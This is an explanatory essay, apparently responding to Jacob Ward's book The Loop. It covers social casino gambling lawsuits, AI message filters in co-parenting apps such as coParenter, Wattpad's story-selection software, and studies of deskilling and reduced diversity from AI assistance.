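Big Fish agreed to let players exclude themselves from its games, to provide information about behaviour disorders, and to let people who run out of chips continue their game without buying more. Huuuge made similar promises about self-exclusion and chips, according to Proskauer's *Social Casino App Operator Loses Biiig in High Stakes Class Action*, and Truth in Advertising reports that Playtika did too.

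The promise about chips seems to be a response to *Kater*. If a player can always continue for free, the company can argue that chips no longer extend the privilege of playing. The promise might help someone who would otherwise buy a small package, but it does little for a heavy spender who wants to bet large amounts. Self-exclusion could help more if addicted players use it and companies respect it.

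The basic business survived the 2021 settlements. In February 2026 Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, sued Playtika and Aristocrat, alleging that they were still running unlicensed gambling apps in the state. The apps he named include Big Fish Casino and Slotomania, two of the games covered by the settlements. He is asking for an end to the games in Washington unless the companies get licences, which the settlements did not achieve. No court has ruled on his claims yet.

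Playtika is now moving away from social casinos, apparently for commercial reasons. Its chief executive said in 2026 that casual games made up 76% of the business and that the company was "stepping back where the return profile is not there", according to mobilegamer.biz's *Playtika leaves social casino behind to focus on casual hits*. Lawsuit costs may have lowered those returns, but he did not give that as the reason.

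Players elsewhere may find it harder to repeat Kater's success. In January 2026 a federal court sent a Tennessee woman's claims against Playtika to private arbitration, according to Playtika's *Commitments and Contingencies*. Her lawsuit had sought refunds for players across the state but excluded those with the largest losses, anyone who had spent $75,000 or more during the period it covered.

### Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon

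The players' lawyers have also sued the platforms, which distribute the games, process the payments and take 30% of them. Apple, Google and Meta say that Section 230 protects them. This US law stops courts from treating internet companies as the publishers of other people's content.

Judge Edward Davila rejected that defence in September 2025 because the companies were not acting as publishers when they processed payments, China Daily (2025) reported. But he dismissed most of the claims in the same ruling. Most states' laws for recovering gambling losses do not cover the platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025). Davila allowed an immediate appeal on Section 230, and the two sides were still filing briefs in July 2026, according to the court documents in EPIC's *In re*. Five years after the first complaint against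 Facebook, the players' claims had not gone to trial.

Under a settlement proposed in July 2026, Amazon would pay $2.5 million and let players pursue 32 game developers for up to about $201.4 million, according to Helling, in *Proposed Settlement of Amazon Social Casino Lawsuit*. Amazon would keep taking its commission. According to Law360's *Amazon's Deal To End Gambling Suit Draws App Makers' Ire*, the developers objected that the settlement would leave them owing $140 million.

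Lawsuits over addictive design have spread to social media. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit let thousands of cases against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap proceed, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. The court did not decide whether Section 230 defeats the claims, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. It also did not find that the products were unlawful.

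### Opening up the data

Ward wants lawsuits to do more than return money. He told Pedersen that courts should make companies hand over their data so the public can see what the companies know about people. The casino cases have revealed only a little of this information. Evidence at the High 5 trial showed that employees deliberately targeted whales. According to the players' lawyers, one woman told the company she was addicted and asked it to close her account, and it tempted her back with free coins.

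Much of the other evidence about targeting came from a leak that exposed the VIP tracking, a filing in which DoubleDown described its analytics to investors, and Meta's own advertising of its lookalike successes. Lawyers may have seen more in private, but most of the companies settled before a trial could make it public. Courts also have little reason to examine the software, since under the legal theory players can win by showing that they bought chips and lost them.

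Ward's other model is a Massachusetts law that, as he describes it, requires casinos and gambling companies to turn over data on the behaviour of their most addicted customers. He cites Natasha Dow Schüll, who studies machine gambling, for the view that signs of addiction are obvious in such data. A similar rule for phone games would let researchers work out how many players get into trouble, instead of relying on those who contact a journalist or a lawyer.

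A disclosure requirement might not cover social casinos. Walcott insisted that DoubleDown was not a gambling company, and many courts outside Washington might agree with him. The requirement would also need to include a duty to act on what the data showed. High 5's customer had told the company she was addicted, so it did not need an algorithm to find out.

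## Apps that guide conversations and select stories

coParenter, a messaging and record-keeping app for separated parents, is Ward's most sympathetic case. In the excerpt from his book that the radio programme Marketplace published, Ward visits Yacqueline, a mother in Northern California. She and her son's father could not settle even small practical matters without verbal abuse. They had been through counselling, mediation, co-parenting classes and a temporary restraining order when a judge told them to send all their messages through the app. Unlike the players of social casino games, they did not choose the software.

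### How coParenter steps into a conversation

The app checks messages for hostile wording. When Yacqueline typed foul language to show Ward how it worked, a pop-up warned her that abuse could set everyone back. The filter can also flag fairly mild messages. In an example from the company's website that Raconteur describes, a parent complains about a new dog and says the two parents had discussed why it was a bad time for a pet. The parent is then asked whether to send a message that "sounds hostile".

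coParenter also looks for familiar negotiations. Jonathan Verk, its co-founder, told Ward that parents have only so many ways to ask to swap days, and that the company had 20,000 agreements on such matters to learn from. When Yacqueline and her ex began discussing karate lessons, the app offered them an informal agreement that thousands of other parents had used for anything from summer camp to cello. They adapted it, and it worked. Parents who get stuck can ask for a human mediator, who joins them by text.

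The ready-made agreements are the part of the app that most resembles the Loop. If the company adds each accepted agreement to its stock, the app will suggest popular arrangements more often, making them more popular still. Ward told Pedersen about an older version of this process, in which companies that publish municipal codes would advise a new town to adopt the rules that 5,000 other clients already had. That is why so many American subdivisions have the same kerbs and cul-de-sacs. Custody arrangements could converge in the same way. But the code publishers standardised towns without AI, and a standard agreement about karate may not deprive a family of anything it would have wanted.

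### The 80% figure

coParenter claims that more than 80% of couples who start using its software never go before a family court judge again. Its launch announcement made a different claim. There, coParenter (2019) said that 81% of the couples in its pilot had resolved all their co-parenting issues without a mediator or legal professional. A couple who settled with a mediator's help would count as a success under the first definition and a failure under the second.

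The company also could not have known that "never" was true. The pilot began in March 2017, so no couple had been using the app for even five years when Ward's book came out. Yacqueline's son was five, and his parents could still go back to court for more than another decade.

The bigger problem is that neither figure has a comparison group. Suppose that 81 of every 100 couples who use the app stay out of court. If 80 of 100 similar couples would have stayed out without it, the app kept one couple out of court. If only 50 would have, it kept out 31. Sherrill Ellsworth, a former judge who co-founded the company, said in the same announcement that up to 80% of cases do not require legal intervention, but she added that many of those families end up in court anyway, so her figure can't serve as the baseline. The mix of users also affects the results, because parents who download the app by choice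 are probably more cooperative than average, and parents under a judge's order are probably less so.

A proper test is feasible. *Evaluation of court-initiated randomized controlled trial of online parent programs* (2023) describes a trial with 221 parents in new divorce or separation cases. Some took one of two online parenting courses and others took none, and researchers then checked court records to see who returned to court over the following year. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial of coParenter.

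The Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, a guide based on research in 2021 and 2022, says that no efficacy data exist for these apps in general. Its researchers had 30 divorce mediators act out high-conflict exchanges on nine apps, not including coParenter. The mediators rated most of the apps between "poor" and "fair", and became less enthusiastic about such apps after trying them. Because the test measured usability, it is weak evidence of whether real parents fight less. The guide also reports a small follow-up study suggesting that apps can help parents in unsafe situations set boundaries.

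### What the apps do now

coParenter was still on Apple's App Store in 2026, at $12.99 a month and with an average of 3.5 stars from 166 ratings. The listing by coParenter still advertises AI filters and unlimited access to live mediators, although a listing can outlast the staff behind it.

Its rivals now use language models to write messages as well as check them. OurFamilyWizard's Tonemeter & Writing Assistant flags language that could raise tension and offers a calmer version, which the parent can send, edit or ignore. During a six-month trial, OurFamilyWizard counted more than 10,000 rewritten messages among 2,500 parents, and 90% of users called the rewrites helpful. That is about four rewrites per parent, so most of them can't have relied on it heavily. One parent, however, reported using it for every message and often accepting its suggestions in full.

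BestInterest goes further by editing the messages a parent receives. Karen Covy's *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace* explains that it removes charged language and works even if the other parent has never installed it. According to the founder's forum post, *Show HN*, it runs mainly on Google's Gemini models. An angry parent whose ex uses BestInterest may never need to learn restraint, because the app removes the insults before the ex sees them. This is closer to what Ward feared than anything he saw coParenter do.

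The British government has paid for similar help. Relate's *AI tools to support co-parent communication* (2025) describes tools that include language analysis and practical advice. OnePlusOne, another charity, received money from the same fund for a free app with a messenger and suggestions for keeping conversations constructive. OnePlusOne's *Separating better* calls the app effective on the basis of interviews, surveys and usage data from over 1,000 users, which is good evidence that parents valued it but weak evidence that it reduced conflict. OnePlusOne's *Separating better app to close* (2026) announced that the app would shut on 20 March 2026 for lack of funding. A follow-up of how its users managed without it would be better evidence about dependence than testimonials.

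*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant experiment, studied couples who were still together but often fought by text. They argued about moderately sore subjects for 16 minutes at a time, and each person tried four conditions: no help, a plain warning about aggressive wording, a neutral suggestion for rephrasing, and a warmer suggestion. The 31 people in the final sample rated how well they had communicated on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 5.00 without help and 5.71 with either kind of suggestion. Plain warnings, the condition closest to the pop-up that Yacqueline saw, scored 5.29, too small an improvement to distinguish from chance.

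These are people's opinions of their own behaviour, and separated couples may respond differently. One of Ward's central claims is that such systems engage only System 1, because parents can follow the prompts without thinking. But many participants told Chan and colleagues that the interruption stopped them from sending something on impulse and gave them time to calm down, which sounds a lot like System 2. A one-tap rewrite fits Ward's claim better, and OurFamilyWizard even advertises that its assistant "takes over that mental load".

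### How Wattpad picks stories

Wattpad is a website where amateurs publish fiction, often a chapter at a time, while readers follow and comment. Ward told Pedersen that software looks for patterns in how those readers react and predicts which stories will be hits. Wattpad then offers the promising ones to publishers and to film and television producers. Netflix has bought several.

Wattpad argues that this brings overlooked audiences to the industry's attention, and Ward accepts that it may in the short term. But he worries that producers will eventually refuse any film that does not fit "one of 50 architectures". He admits that people in Hollywood think this already happens, but says nobody has built it into a coded system before.

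The deep-learning engineer who reviewed The Loop on NetGalley thought Ward had misread his own interviews. To the engineer, they show that Wattpad measures engagement, meaning whether a story excites its community, and not which emotion it produces, so Wattpad has no reason to look for stories that all provoke the same feeling. The engineer also offered a simpler explanation for bland culture, that anything made for a mass audience has to avoid offending people.

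The engineer is probably right about the measurement, but engagement can narrow choices too, depending on how a company uses it. Suppose 2% of a conventional romance's 100,000 readers comment, and 20% of a strange novella's 5,000 readers do. The romance gets more comments, 2,000 to 1,000, but the novella's comment rate is ten times the romance's. A system that ranks by rate could find the kind of book a cautious publisher would miss, while one that looks for resemblance to earlier hits would tend to rank it low. Wattpad seems to have relied partly on resemblance too. When it launched a book imprint in 2019, it said that its Story DNA software also analysed features of the text such as sentence structure and word use.

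Naver, the South Korean internet company, bought Wattpad in 2021 for about $600 million. Wattpad later became part of Webtoon Entertainment, Naver's digital comics business, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2024. It is harder to establish what happened to the selection software, or how often editors overrule it. A useful test of whether Ward was right would compare the variety of stories that producers bought from Wattpad with the variety they bought elsewhere. A list of the films that came out of Wattpad would not settle the question, since it would leave out the stories the software did not select.

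### Do people lose the skill?

Ward had both of his long-term predictions in mind well before the book appeared. The programme for his October 2019 talk included the questions of whether divorced parents with an AI coach could get along without it, and whether people would end up "reading and watching the same thing over and over". The first question is about deskilling. He told Pedersen that he can no longer find his way anywhere without his phone, and expects other abilities to disappear too.

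The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had begun using software to spot growths in the bowel. It compares examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

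A fall of six percentage points is large, and these were experienced doctors. But the researchers did not randomly assign clinics or doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. The study also ended too soon to show whether the doctors would have recovered their earlier performance with practice.

Unlike those doctors, Yacqueline's son has no established skill to lose, and Ward fears he will never acquire one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) is a better comparison for his case. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those who worked without one. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to do better than people who had it write the code.

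Both results make Ward's worry more plausible than it was in 2022, but they fall far short of supporting his claim that the effects of coParenter will probably last "across generations". One covers a few months of medical work and the other a single programming session, and neither deals with family arguments. No researcher could yet have followed a child who grew up with such an app into adulthood.

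Accounts from parents and couples suggest that people both learn from these apps and come to depend on them. A participant in the study by Chan and colleagues remembered which phrases the assistant had called hurtful and avoided them in later arguments. Yacqueline told Ward that she swears less than she used to, but also that she doesn't see herself communicating with her ex outside the app. Ward asks whether these are "training wheels that never come off". The Australian National University's guide says that any court order to use an app should have an expiry date. Parents and the court would then find out whether the parents could manage without it.

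### Does the work become more alike?

The evidence for sameness is stronger, at least over short periods. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote unaided.

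Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a similar pattern when they reanalysed five earlier experiments in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. Ideas from people using ChatGPT were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. In a task to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine people who used ChatGPT independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Each writer in these experiments had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss appeared only when someone compared the whole group's work. This pattern is quite close to what Ward describes, and an individual user would find it hard to notice. The experiments also partly meet the NetGalley engineer's request for studies instead of speculation.

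Still, the experiments tested software that supplies ideas, while Wattpad's software chose among stories people had already written. The experiments also lacked feedback, because nobody trained new software on the results or asked the same people to write again. They show that a single use of a shared tool can make a group's work more alike. Ward predicts that this effect will build up until people lose sight of what they like, but nobody has measured that.

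A participant in the study by Chan and colleagues raised the same concern about private conversation, saying that very detailed guidance might make people "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality". Ward worries about the "bland collegiality" of parents who read from prompts, but it may be a considerable improvement for parents who had been exchanging abuse.

### Gabriel Nicholas's criticism

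Nicholas complained in his *Washington Post* review that Ward used ethically ambiguous cases to argue that AI is bad "almost without exception". In the extracts on Book Marks, he suggests that Ward learned the wrong lesson from earlier critics of technology, who had questioned the accepted opinion of their time by looking at it from every side. By 2022 the accepted opinion was suspicion of technology, and he thought Ward went along with it. A shorter review under Nicholas's name on the book's Goodreads page calls Ward a fine storyteller but files the book under "Wake Up, Sheeple!"

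The criticism that Ward portrays AI as bad "almost without exception" is too strong, given how he treats coParenter. He lets Yacqueline explain at length how much the app has helped her, then writes, "I don't know whether this is good or bad." He also cites research that children benefit from joint custody even when their parents are often in conflict, and acknowledges that her son now has the benefit of both parents.

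But Ward is less cautious in the rest of the sentence. He is unsure whether the effect is good, yet he says he knows it is "incredibly powerful" and likely to last across generations. His evidence for its size is only one mother's experience and some company statistics. Almost all the questions that follow are about what the boy might fail to learn. Ward does not ask what the boy would have learned from listening to his parents abuse each other, or from losing contact with one of them.

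That omission is the part of Nicholas's criticism that still holds. Counselling, church, classes and mediation had all failed Yacqueline before the judge ordered her to use the app. The app may have narrowed the words she used, but it also made shared parenting possible. Ward would have to weigh those two effects against each other to count her case as a loss of choice, and he leaves that to the reader.
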